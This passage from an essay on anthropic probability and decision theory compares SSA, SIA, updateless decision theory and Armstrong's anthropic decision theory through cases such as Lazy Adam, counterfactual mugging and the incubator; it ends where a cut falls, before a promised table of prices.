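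A simpler complaint is that SSA misleads Adam. Bostrom answers that any probabilistic method misleads some people in unusual circumstances. If 90 of 100 prisoners are in cells painted blue on the outside, the other 10 are in red ones, and all of them follow SSA and bet on blue, 90 win and the other 10 are merely unlucky. Bostrom admits that Eden is more complicated, and the comparison seems weak, because if we ran the experiment in many separate Edens, a deer would appear in about one in 10,000 of them, and nearly every Adam who relied on SSA would be wrong.

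A defender of SSA could reply that if all those Edens existed in one world, SSA would itself give each Adam a credence of about 1/10,000 that a deer will pass, because the total population would hardly depend on any one deer. (Bostrom likewise holds that the doomsday argument fails if there are many extraterrestrial civilizations.) But then Adam's near-certainty depends on the other Edens not existing, and it is hard to see why distant Edens should matter so much to whether a deer will pass his cave.

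### A fair chance and an unfair credence

In another of Bostrom's cases, an amateur scientist called Joe is alone in the cosmos. He builds a quantum device that outputs a random digit and connects it to a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless the digit is zero. Quantum physics gives zero a chance of 1/10. Under SSA, Joe's credence in zero is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/10,001) ≈ 0.999

This seems to conflict with Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires an agent to match its credence to the known objective chance unless it has "inadmissible" evidence, such as a glimpse of a coin that has already landed. Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of his own position is also inadmissible, because objective chances summarize facts about the world, and those facts don't include which observer Joe is.

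That makes Joe's beliefs consistent, but his evidence is quite unlike that of an onlooker who glimpses a coin after it lands. The landing causes what the onlooker sees, whereas the digit doesn't exist yet and has no effect on what Joe now knows. His credence differs from the chance only because SSA treats him as a random member of a class that may later include 10,000 clones.

### Changing the reference class

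Adam's credence in the deer rises only because his reference class includes his descendants. If the class excludes them, the weights of the two worlds are d × 2/2 and (1 − d) × 2/2, so his credence stays at 1/10,000. If it includes some of them, N in the formula is the number of class members instead of the number of people. His credence in the deer then reaches 1/2 when the no-deer world has about 20,000 class members.

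*Observation Selection Theory*, the next chapter of Bostrom's book, avoids the strange results by applying SSA to "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's life, and letting different moments have different reference classes. Someone who knows he is one of the first two people can then use a class that excludes everyone who knows they came later. Bostrom doesn't require the narrower class, and anyone willing to accept the conclusions about Adam and UN++ may keep the universal one.

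Bostrom rejects the minimal class, the obvious choice for a narrow one, because it makes some ordinary evidence useless. Suppose you are one of three men in separate rooms. On one theory, two of the men have black beards and one has a white beard. On another, one has a black beard and two have white ones. The theories start out equally likely, and you find that your beard is black. If the class includes all three men, the first theory's probability rises to 2/3, but with the minimal class it stays at 1/2, because somebody has your evidence on either theory. Cosmologists would face the same problem with theories of a universe so large that every possible observation is made by somebody, because no observation could favor one such theory over another.

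So Bostrom needs a reference class wide enough to include the white-bearded men but narrow enough to exclude Adam's descendants. Members of both groups know they are not the person doing the reasoning, so it is hard to justify treating the groups differently without first looking at which answer seems right. Bostrom openly counts the implausible results as a reason not to insist on the universal class, but this gives Adam little guidance if he doesn't already know which results are implausible.

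### SIA and the lottery

SIA removes the effect without requiring a choice of reference class. Adam's descendants will know that they aren't the first people, so SIA doesn't count them, and the weights are again in the ratio d to 1 − d. Equivalently, SIA makes the populous world N/2 times as likely, which cancels SSA's factor of 2/N.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses this cancellation against the doomsday argument and says that the chance of disaster then returns to the ordinary estimate. The cancellation also helps with a case from Schwarz, in which humanity has built a device that will destroy everyone if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and will otherwise ensure survival for millions of years. Given our early place in history, SSA makes an even digit almost certain, while SIA leaves its probability at 1/2. Bostrom recognizes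 this advantage but rejects SIA because it also strongly favors any cosmological theory that posits more observers like us.

Combined with EDT, however, SIA produces a case like that of the deer. Suppose an agent cares only about how much money goes to a certain charity. It has $10, which it can donate or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also easily make copies of itself in any state of mind. The agent is considering a policy called "buy and copy", under which it buys the ticket and does nothing more if the ticket loses. If the ticket wins, the agent donates the $100 and then makes 1,000 copies of itself in exactly the state of mind it is in now, still considering the policy.

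Given this policy, 1,001 positions share the agent's present evidence if the ticket wins, and only one does if it loses. Under SIA,

P(win, given buy and copy) = (0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 0.91

An EDT agent therefore expects the charity to get $91 from the policy and $10 from a direct donation. It buys the ticket, although anyone calculating in advance would expect the charity to get only $1 from it. With k copies instead of 1,000, the probability of winning is (k + 1)/(k + 100), so the agent prefers the ticket to donating whenever k is above ten.

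A CDT agent that uses SIA doesn't make this mistake. If it expects to buy and copy, it too is 91% confident that the ticket wins. But it gives probability 10/11 to being one of the copies, whose choice no longer affects the charity. With probability 1/11 it is the original and has the usual 1% chance of winning, so buying costs the charity $9 on average. It therefore expects the policy of buying and copying to lose about 82 cents, and it donates the $10. An EDT agent that uses the minimal reference class also donates, because both outcomes contain somebody with its evidence, so its credence in winning stays at 1%. The same two pairings matched the ex ante optimum for Beauty's coupons and the absent-minded driver.

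The copies have to share the agent's evidence at the time of the decision. If the agent planned to put them in sealed white rooms instead, its credence in winning would still be 1% when it chose. It would become confident of having won only if it later found itself in a white room. In Lazy Adam, by contrast, the extra people matter under SSA because they don't share Adam's evidence.

### Must a one-boxer resolve to have children?

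The agent's conditional probabilities in these cases can look even more impressive than a good predictor's record. They look very different to an outsider who knows the setup and the agent's choice but doesn't reason as one of the people in the story:

| | Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | Lazy Adam | Buy and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | Box is full | Deer comes | Ticket wins |
| Agent's probability, given the act | 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.91 |
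| Outsider's probability, given the act | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Why the agent expects it | The forecast tracks the choice | SSA, universal class | SIA, with copies |

An outsider could check the predictor by watching a thousand people choose and counting the full boxes. Someone who watched a thousand Adams make the same resolution would probably see no deer. Believers in acausal influence can therefore take one box and still refuse to rely on the deer, because one-boxing reliably goes with getting the million, while nothing makes deer appear when people plan to have children.

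Functional decision theory gives this answer directly. The predictor's forecast depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, but the deer and the lottery draw don't. Someone who follows the ex ante optimal policy also takes one box and ignores the serpent's methods. Given the prior chances and the payoffs above, Adam's resolve is worth about −1,000.

EDT uses conditional probabilities regardless of where they come from. An agent who one-boxes because of EDT must therefore make the resolve if she accepts SSA with the universal reference class, and must buy the ticket if she accepts SIA. She can avoid both results by switching to the minimal reference class, but that brings back the difficulty about evidence in a large universe, and she can still be exploited in Conitzer's colored-rooms case.

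An EDT agent might instead act only on correlations that an outsider would also expect. This would exclude the deer and the lottery but keep the predictor. It would also keep the smoking lesion, since an outsider unaware of the agent's cravings would still expect smokers to have the lesion. But EDT normally tells an agent to use all of its evidence, and this restriction would require Adam to set aside his knowledge that he is one of the first two people.

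## Deciding from updated credences or from the prior

Anyone who thinks Adam's plan is foolish can blame SSA for making him so confident that a deer will come. But an agent's updated credence can favor a worse policy even when nobody disputes the credence. Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, devised the standard example there, and a later thread, *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem?*, gives a simpler version.

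### Ten people and a coin

Ten people all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. An organizer puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads, he picks one of them at random to be a "decider". On tails, he picks nine. He tells each person only whether she herself is a decider, then asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". Their answers determine the donation:

| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
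|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of saying yea is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, and a policy of saying nay is worth $700, so the ten people would agree to say nay.

Suppose Ann is one of them and learns that she is a decider. She was nine times as likely to be one on tails as on heads, so her credence in tails rises to 0.9. If she assumes that all the deciders will answer alike, yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. Nay is still worth $700, so an EDT agent in her position says yea. All the deciders can reason the same way, and if they do, the charity gets $550 on average.

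The rival rules for self-locating credence all give tails a credence of 0.9. All ten people exist however the coin lands, so SIA agrees with SSA when SSA's reference class is all ten. The minimal reference class gives the same answer because Ann knows which of the ten she is. She rules out every world in which she isn't a decider, which leaves nine equally likely tails worlds for each heads world. Double halfing therefore doesn't protect an EDT agent here, although it did in Sleeping Beauty. As in Conitzer's colored rooms, the deciders have slightly different evidence but still choose alike.

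A CDT agent's answer depends on what she expects the others to say. If she expects yea, saying yea is worth $910 and saying nay only $70, because on tails her answer would differ from the others'. If she expects nay, saying yea is worth $10 and saying nay $700. Both policies are ratifiable, so CDT allows the better one without requiring it.

Several people in the thread object that the $910 figure assumes the other deciders will agree, but the figures for the policies assume this too. Even if Ann is certain that the others would match a nay but not that they would match a yea, she does better by saying yea whenever the probability that they would all match a yea on tails is above about 0.77.

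Imagine that the group plays 100 rounds, with exactly average luck. Ann is a decider in 45 of the 50 tails rounds and in 5 of the 50 heads rounds:

| | Everyone always says yea | Everyone always says nay |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 rounds in which Ann is a decider | $45,500 | $35,000 |
| The 50 rounds in which she isn't | $9,500 | $35,000 |
| Total | $55,000 | $70,000 |

Ann's calculation is right about the rounds in which she decides. According to one reply in the thread, her mistake is to leave out the other rounds, in which somebody else following the same policy does great damage. Ann can answer that she has just learned this isn't one of those rounds.

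Updating would cause no trouble if one person made the choice alone. Suppose an outsider opens one door at random, learns whether the person behind it is a decider, and then chooses for everyone. Saying yea if she finds a decider and nay otherwise is worth $805 on average, more than always saying nay. But if the organizer always led her to a decider's door, she would learn nothing about the coin from finding one, and she should say nay. The deciders as a group are in this second situation, because at least one of them exists whichever way the coin lands.

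Another suggestion, which Bostrom made about an earlier version of the puzzle, is to divide responsibility. If the coin lands tails, Ann is one of nine deciders, so she counts a ninth of the donation. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. Both figures are a fifth of the original policy values, so dividing responsibility always gives the same answer as deciding from the prior. But Ann wants the charity to have more money and has no interest in her share of the credit. It is also unclear why her share should be a ninth when she could stop the whole donation by disagreeing.

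In the earlier version, a coin determines whether 18 or 2 of an agent's 20 copies wake up in green rooms, and the rest wake up in red ones. If the green-room copies all accept an offer, each of them gains $1 and each red-room copy loses $3. A copy that wakes in a green room expects a total gain of $5.60 from accepting, although the expected total from the same policy was −$20 before the copies woke. Psy-Kosh pointed out that the same conflict arises when ordinary people draw marbles, so copying doesn't cause it.

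### Counting a calculator's answer twice

The conflict can also arise when the number of people stays the same. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses an example from Paul Christiano, in which an agent thinks a mathematical statement X is 50% likely to be true. The agent consults a calculator that is right 99% of the time, which reports that X is true. Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

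A single agent should reject this bet. The agent's credence in X is now 0.99, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. The agent should accept only if the possible loss is below $99.

Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of the agent face this decision, each with its own calculator, and that the agent cares about their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99N calculators report that it is. If X is false, only 0.01N do. An EDT agent treats its choice as settling what all the copies with the same reading do, so after updating it values the bet at

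0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = $0.88N

It accepts, and would still accept if the possible loss were $9,800. Its betting odds correspond to a probability of 99.99%, although its credence is 99%. Using the prior probability of X instead gives

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.5N

Under the prior, the agent accepts only if the possible loss is below $99, as it would if it were alone.

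The updated calculation uses the calculator's reliability twice, first to make X 99 times as likely to be true as false, and then to make the stakes 99 times as large if X is true, because 99 times as many copies would take the bet. A CDT agent with a credence of 0.99 avoids this double counting, since its own bet doesn't change what its copies win. So does an EDT agent that thinks its choice also determines what copies with the opposite reading do. If every copy bets on whatever its own calculator reports, the total is −$9.01N whether or not X is true.

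Christiano thinks EDT is right to count the copies, and that the mistake was to update first. In his view, an EDT agent should start from its prior and consider what would happen if everyone with its observations made a given choice. Its observations affect this calculation through the number of copies who share them. Updating describes what happens inside the calculation, so the agent shouldn't also do it beforehand. If "belief" means the odds at which someone would bet, the agent does believe X at 99%, but this belief results from the calculation. Christiano argues that the usual justifications for updating concern betting, so they give no reason to feed updated beliefs into EDT.

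DiGiovanni objects that Christiano still uses principles such as simplicity to choose a prior. If such principles can make one prior better than another without appeal to bets, they can presumably also make one way of updating better than another. The agent in the story also seems to have learned something about X, even if no one offers it a bet.

### When the agent already knows everything relevant

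Even an agent with no uncertainty left can face this conflict. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem from Gibbard and Harper in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in each before it chooses. Suppose the agent also knows that the predictor doesn't run simulations, so it has no doubt about its position.

Whether the agent sees the million or an empty box, taking both boxes gets it an extra $1,000. Once it has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so EDT agrees with CDT that it should take both.

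But the predictor foresees this and usually leaves the large box empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, always taking only the large box is worth $990,000 and always taking both is worth $11,000, the same values as with an opaque box. Always taking only the large box is therefore the better policy, even though it means leaving $1,000 behind on the rare occasions when that box is visibly empty. An agent might try to avoid that loss by taking only the large box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Either prediction would then come true, and Meacham assumes that the predictor would leave the box empty.

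In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends taking both boxes, though he accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1 million and most people who take both get $1,000.

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a case where the better policy has an even less appealing consequence. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of this game before, and you will never meet Omega again.

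Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and gets you nothing. Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of a quantum universe, so you can't pay in the hope of winning the prize in another branch. LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse when Omega asks, though both would see the value of agreeing beforehand.

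You know who and where you are, and you know how the coin landed. CDT and EDT agree about the choice, and you want only to have more money. Yet the best act depends on whether you evaluate your options using what you now know or using the prior. The best act can therefore change while your credences stay fixed and correct.

Some commenters try to make paying seem more natural. One imagines that a company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has only two left. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you to repay him. Most people probably would, but you will see Bob again, and he was doing you a favor. Another commenter argues that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when the coin lands tails, you have to pay when it does. A third replies that you might well have wanted that before the coin landed, but you are now deciding after it has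 landed.

### Choosing without updating

Updateless choice means picking the policy that is best under the prior, then doing what it prescribes for whatever one observes. Wei Dai (2009) originally proposed this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, writing from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y.

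The algorithm represents the possible worlds as programs, some of which run S or something logically equivalent to it. For each possible Y, it works out how these programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It weights the results by its prior over the programs and returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never sets a program's probability to zero because of what it has observed. If a program never runs S on input X, and nothing else in it depends on what S would return, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option and so doesn't affect the choice.

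When Omega asks for the money, the algorithm still considers the heads world, because Omega's prediction there depends on what S returns when it learns that the coin landed tails. The algorithm therefore weights both worlds at 1/2, and pays if doing so raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. Wei Dai leaves open how an algorithm should work out such logical connections, and assumes it has a "mathematical intuition" that can estimate them.

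An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. It states a probability of red before each draw, and a standard scoring rule rewards accuracy. Its best policy is to state the proportion of red balls remaining, 1/2 at first, then 4/9 after a red ball or 5/9 after a white one. An agent that updated its credences would give the same answers. The two agents can act differently if what an agent does after one observation affects what happens if it observes something else, as with Omega, or if several linked agents follow the same policy, as with Ann and the calculators.

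McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later form of the rule. The agent considers every complete mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a full account of how the world-programs run, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent finds the best mapping, f\*, before it looks at its input X, then returns f\*(X). Because it evaluates all its responses together, it can't end up with a poor combination in which each response is best given the others. The forgetful agent who had to go left or right twice could settle on left-left when she tested her choices separately, but an agent that compares whole mappings goes right both times.

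The rule makes the dispute between halfers and thirders irrelevant to action. DiGiovanni, who defends updating, agrees that it doesn't matter how someone who follows updateless EDT forms their self-locating beliefs. Two such agents with the same prior over worlds and the same values will make the same choice, even if on waking one assigns tails a probability of 1/2 and the other 2/3.

### Why decide from a standpoint you don't occupy?

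DiGiovanni argues that an agent should decide by considering how likely each world is now and what influence the agent's choice might have, causal or acausal. Someone who has learned that Omega's coin landed tails therefore gives the heads world no weight, even though it once had a probability of 1/2. DiGiovanni sees no reason to give up something in the actual world for a prize in one that doesn't exist, and told a commenter who pressed the point that the real world has its own problems to fix.

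DiGiovanni points out that Beauty could avoid the loss on her bets by committing herself on Sunday, and the same applies here. An agent that hears about Omega before the toss still has credence 1/2 in heads, so it commits to paying if it can bind itself. Ann's group would likewise bind themselves to say nay. An agent "born into" the problem first hears of it when Omega asks for the money, so it has no chance to commit beforehand and can only choose between losing $100 and keeping it.

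One might wonder what it means to endorse a way of updating while binding oneself not to act on it. DiGiovanni replies that there is no inconsistency. A commitment removes some acts, and EDT gives no advice about acts that are no longer available. The agent uses its updated beliefs whenever it still has a choice. (DiGiovanni notes that Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", on which what is rational for you now depends only on your present state of mind, is a precedent for this.)

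DiGiovanni allows that someone might take it as a basic principle that decisions should be optimal under the prior, and doesn't claim to be able to refute them. But if an agent's losses matter only given that principle, they aren't an independent argument for it. The $4,950 is an average over two worlds, and someone who refuses Omega's request after tails is $100 richer than someone who pays.

A commenter raised a different worry. Agents that can modify themselves will often have reason to become updateless, because it helps them from then on. Agents that have stopped updating might therefore eventually make most decisions in the universe, and it would be odd if updating were correct but hardly any agents did it. DiGiovanni finds this unsurprising, because those agents' predecessors bound them not to update, and nobody has bound us that way.

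The argument seems strongest for someone who meets Omega without warning, but the ten people did occupy the earlier standpoint. They can meet before the toss, agree to say nay, and go to their rooms sincerely intending to do so. But unless the agreement is binding, each EDT decider will recalculate and say yea. The ten can foresee this, and would give up as much as $150 of the charity's money for a device that held them to their plan, even though none of them will have changed their values or made an error about the coin.

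### Whether the power to commit excuses a theory

The defense that a committed agent avoids the loss resembles what Meacham calls the Binding Principle. According to this principle, if a decision theory gives bad results only for agents that can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it. Meacham takes the principle from a paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who discuss a case in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does with the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would take a large but finite number.

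The principle would help EDT considerably. In a case Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent would rather win $2 than $1 if told it will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told it will lose, so it bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 overall. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7 overall.

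An EDT agent that could bind itself before hearing the news would also bet on the Yankees, and it would bind itself to take only one transparent box. A CDT agent can't always do better by binding itself, because no commitment can influence a forecast made before the agent was born. So under the Binding Principle, defenders of EDT could again claim that its followers end up richer.

Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which agents can bind themselves is a different problem, with more options. If a theory gives bad advice to agents who can't bind themselves, the fact that they would have done fine in another situation doesn't excuse it. It might be excused if no theory could do better without binding, but some theories can.

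His example is "committal decision theory", which tells an agent to do what it would have committed itself to doing, given its initial credences and utilities. The agent needs neither willpower nor an earlier plan. Under an evidential version, Ann says nay because that is what she would have committed to, and she can say nay as easily as yea.

People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable according to its initial credences instead of its current ones. He answers that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility with current credences, asking this assumes the standard theory. If it means doing what committal theory recommends, an agent that follows that theory is doing what is reasonable by its current credences.

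That seems right, but it leaves both sides without a neutral test. Meacham proposes to judge theories by how intuitive their verdicts are, and committal theory has problems of its own. Its evidential version implies that you should take one box when both are transparent, which he counts as counterintuitive. It also implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar she enjoys, because the best plan is to go and not drink, even though she expects to give in once there. By this test, updating looks worse in Ann's case, where everyone wants the same thing and predictably gets less of it, but better in the counterfactual mugging, where refusing to pay strikes many people as obviously correct.

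A later post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, suggests treating these verdicts as cooperation with one's past self rather than as part of decision theory. On this view, someone could pay Omega for roughly the reason they would keep a promise, while accepting that paying doesn't maximize expected utility.

### Which prior?

An agent that decides from "the prior" has to know which credences count as the prior. Meacham mentions that they could be the agent's actual first credences, the credences it ought to have with no evidence at all, or the initial credences of an ideal subject in its situation. On the first option, an adult's choices could depend on guesses made in infancy. The other two avoid this but require there to be a fact about what one should believe before learning anything.

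The choice of prior can change the verdict. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. With p at 1/2, the best policy changes twice as you learn more:

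| What you know | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| You will meet one of the two | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| You have met Omega, but not how the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 |
| You have met Omega and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |

Someone who wants to pay Omega has to update on having met it but not on how the coin landed. Otherwise, the decision depends on how likely it was that No-mega, a creature who never appeared, would have appeared instead. Some commenters answer that for every No-mega one can imagine another creature that rewards people for paying, so the two cancel out. They may cancel, but whether they do depends on the prior.

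The choice is harder when the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Omega replaces the coin flip with a fact such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even or odd. You have to choose your decision algorithm before you can calculate the digit, but you will have time to calculate it once Omega asks for the money. If you think the two answers are equally likely when you choose, you probably want an algorithm that pays even after it has proved which one is correct. The other answer is then a mathematical contradiction, and an agent that could calculate faster might never have taken it seriously.

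Updating on proofs can also lead to the double counting in the calculator case. Suppose Y1 and Y2 are independent statements, each 50% likely to be true, and X is the claim that both are true. Half of N copies try to prove Y1, the other half try to prove Y2, and everyone whose statement is true succeeds. Anyone with a proof may bet on X, winning $1 if it is true and losing $1.50 if it is false. A successful copy's credence in X is 1/2, so for a single agent this is a bad bet. But all N copies have a proof if X is true, and only N/2 do if just one statement is true. If the copy thinks that everyone with a proof will choose as it does, EDT values the bet at 0.5 × N − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.5 = $0.125N. Before the proof attempts, X had a probability of 1/4, and the same policy was worth 0.25 × N − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.5 = −$0.125N.

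DiGiovanni recommends that anyone who wants to become updateless bind themselves now, using their current prior. A commenter doubts that this is a natural stopping point. Suppose you resolve today that if you ever decide updateless choice is correct, you will adopt today's prior and not the one you have by then. When that day comes, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen, and only happened not to know about the idea. If you can act on a resolution you never made, you could just as well use the prior you had at fifteen. DiGiovanni replies that someone who updates has no mistake to correct, because they are not choosing from their earlier self's view of the options.

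## How much an agent values its copies

An agent that chooses from its prior needs to know how much it cares about its copies, even though it doesn't need to know which copy it is. Armstrong's *Anthropics* (2012), a technical report subtitled "why probability isn't enough", argues that the right self-locating credence doesn't determine a choice by itself. The agent also needs a view on whether its copies' decisions are linked to its own, whether their gains matter to it, and how much responsibility it bears for what they all do together.

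A difference in decision theory can cancel out a difference in how much an agent values its copies. When Beauty bought coupons on tails, she paid more under EDT than under CDT because she also counted the coupon she would buy at the other waking. If she doesn't care about that waking, she counts only the current coupon, and her highest price under EDT equals her credence in tails. A selfish EDT agent therefore pays as much as an altruistic CDT agent with the same credence.

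### Total and divided responsibility

Suppose a plan goes ahead only if every copy of Beauty votes for it. One copy votes if the coin landed heads, and two vote if it landed tails. The copies are identical, so they vote the same way. The plan costs a charity £30 on heads and earns it £20 on tails. Under total responsibility, each copy counts the whole result, since she could have blocked the plan by voting no. If they divide responsibility, as Bostrom suggested for deciders like Ann, each of the two copies on tails counts only half of the result.

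A halfer who takes total responsibility values the plan at 1/2 × 20 − 1/2 × 30 = −£5. A thirder who divides responsibility values it at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 30 = −£3.33. Here are all four combinations, along with a second plan that earns £50 on tails:

| | £20 on tails | £50 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, total responsibility | −£5.00 | +£10.00 |
| SSA, divided responsibility | −£10.00 | −£2.50 |
| SIA, total responsibility | +£3.33 | +£23.33 |
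| SIA, divided responsibility | −£3.33 | +£6.67 |

Moving from SSA to SIA doubles the weight of tails relative to heads, and dividing responsibility halves the stakes on tails, so a halfer who takes total responsibility and a thirder who divides it always vote the same way. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, says that their different probabilities become "empty slogans" because the difference never affects what they do.

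This cancellation depends on the reference class. If m linked agents share the responsibility, SIA's weight for a world changes from prior × n to prior × n/m. In general, this matches SSA's weight, prior × n/N, only if m equals N, so that the reference class contains exactly the agents who share the decision.

For example, suppose a machine tosses two coins. If both land heads, it creates three people, one each in Rooms 1, 2 and 3. Each of the other three results creates one person, in a different room for each result. A sign in each room truthfully rules out one of the other two rooms. Everyone then chooses between two payments to a charity, which gets nothing if they disagree. Payment A is $12 if both coins land heads and nothing otherwise. Payment B is $6 if both land heads and $2.40 otherwise.

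| | Credence in two heads | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, responsibility divided by three | 1/2 | $2.00 | $2.20 |
| SSA, total responsibility, all three people in the class | 1/4 | $3.00 | $3.30 |
| SSA, total responsibility, class without the room ruled out | 1/3 | $4.00 | $3.60 |

SIA with divided responsibility matches SSA with the wider class but not with the narrower one.

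### Choosing without a self-locating credence

Armstrong doesn't recommend either way of assigning responsibility, and his anthropic decision theory (ADT) leaves out self-locating credences. The agent works out which decisions are linked to its own, then maximizes expected utility as if it controlled them all, weighting each world by its ordinary prior probability. ADT closely resembles updateless choice but puts more emphasis on the utility function, which has to specify how the agent values its copies.

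The 2017 revision of the paper bases the theory on three principles. The first, *anthropic diachronic consistency*, is that an agent can commit itself to a later choice even if it will be copied or lose its memory in the meantime, as long as its preferences stay the same. The second, *irrelevant outside details*, is that adding or removing something that has no bearing on the agents' decisions or their results shouldn't change what the agents do. The third, *irrelevant inside details*, is that agents should make the same choice in any two situations with the same prior probabilities, possible linked decisions and utilities for those decisions.

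Consistency is enough for an ordinary Beauty with fixed goals, because she can plan on Sunday. Armstrong defends consistency on the grounds that if an agent's preferences will change predictably, someone can exploit it by trading with it before and after the change. But Bostrom's "incubator" version of the problem has no Sunday on which to plan. A machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, in rooms that look the same. The outside-details principle lets us add an earlier Beauty who shares these people's goals and plans for them. If they are selfish, no earlier Beauty could share all their goals, so the argument has to rely on the inside-details principle.

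### Six attitudes and three prices

Suppose each person in the incubator can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Someone with impersonal goals wants only to further some cause, which needn't be a nice one (Armstrong suggests hugging sick orphans or drowning kittens). On tails, both people buy and both profits go to the cause:

Value of buying = 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

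She pays up to 2/3. So does a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains, because the sum is the same. She doesn't need to care about the whole world, as long as she doesn't mind whether she or her copy gets a chocolate bar, even if she would hate Snow White to get it.

An average utilitarian divides the total gain on tails by two, because two people share it. Buying is then worth 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x, so she pays only up to 1/2. The form of the payment can have the same effect on a Beauty with impersonal goals. Suppose the experimenters pay her in textbooks that she has to read at once, and she needs the knowledge for her cause a week later. If the coin landed tails, she will have forgotten whatever she read on Monday, so two wins do her no more good than one, and she too pays up to 1/2.

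The average utilitarian also has to decide whom to average over. If she includes k bystanders who exist however the coin lands and never bet, her highest price is

2(1 + k)/(4 + 3k)

This is 1/2 with no bystanders, 4/7 with one, and just under 2/3 with a thousand. These are also SSA's credences in tails when its reference class includes the same bystanders. The problem of choosing a reference class therefore becomes a question about whose welfare counts. That may be an improvement, since two people can care about different groups without either being mistaken about the coin.

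It is harder to say how selfish people should bet. In 2011, Armstrong argued that they should bet like average utilitarians, because a selfish person who buys loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails, whatever happens to anybody else. Beluga replied in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that they should pay up to 2/3. Suppose a gnome is already sitting in each of the two rooms when the machine tosses the coin, and each gnome adopts the goals of any human who appears in its room. A human is certain to appear in a given gnome's room on tails but has only an even chance on heads. A gnome that sees a human should therefore think tails twice as likely as heads, and should advise a selfish human to pay up to 2/3. The human knows nothing that the gnome doesn't, so she seems to have no reason to ignore the advice.

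The 2017 revision allows both prices, for two kinds of selfishness. Call the two possible people Jack and Roger. On tails, both exist. On heads, only one does, and it is equally likely to be either of them. Jack's utilities from buying are:

| | Heads, only Jack exists | Heads, only Roger exists | Tails, both exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Physically selfish Jack | −x | 0 | 1 − x |
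| Psychologically selfish Jack | −x | −x | 1 − x |

A physically selfish Jack cares about one particular person and is indifferent to worlds where that person doesn't exist. Buying at price x is worth 1/2 − 3x/4 to him, so he pays up to 2/3. A psychologically selfish Jack identifies with whoever has his mind. If Roger is exactly like him, a world with only Roger is the same to him as one with only Jack, and he counts Roger's loss as his own. Buying is then worth 1/2 − x to him, so he pays up to 1/2. He would also willingly step into a teleporter that scans him, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original, while a physically selfish Jack might refuse.

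A commenter on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* adds people who care about everyone's money, but only in worlds where they themselves exist. Here are all the prices:

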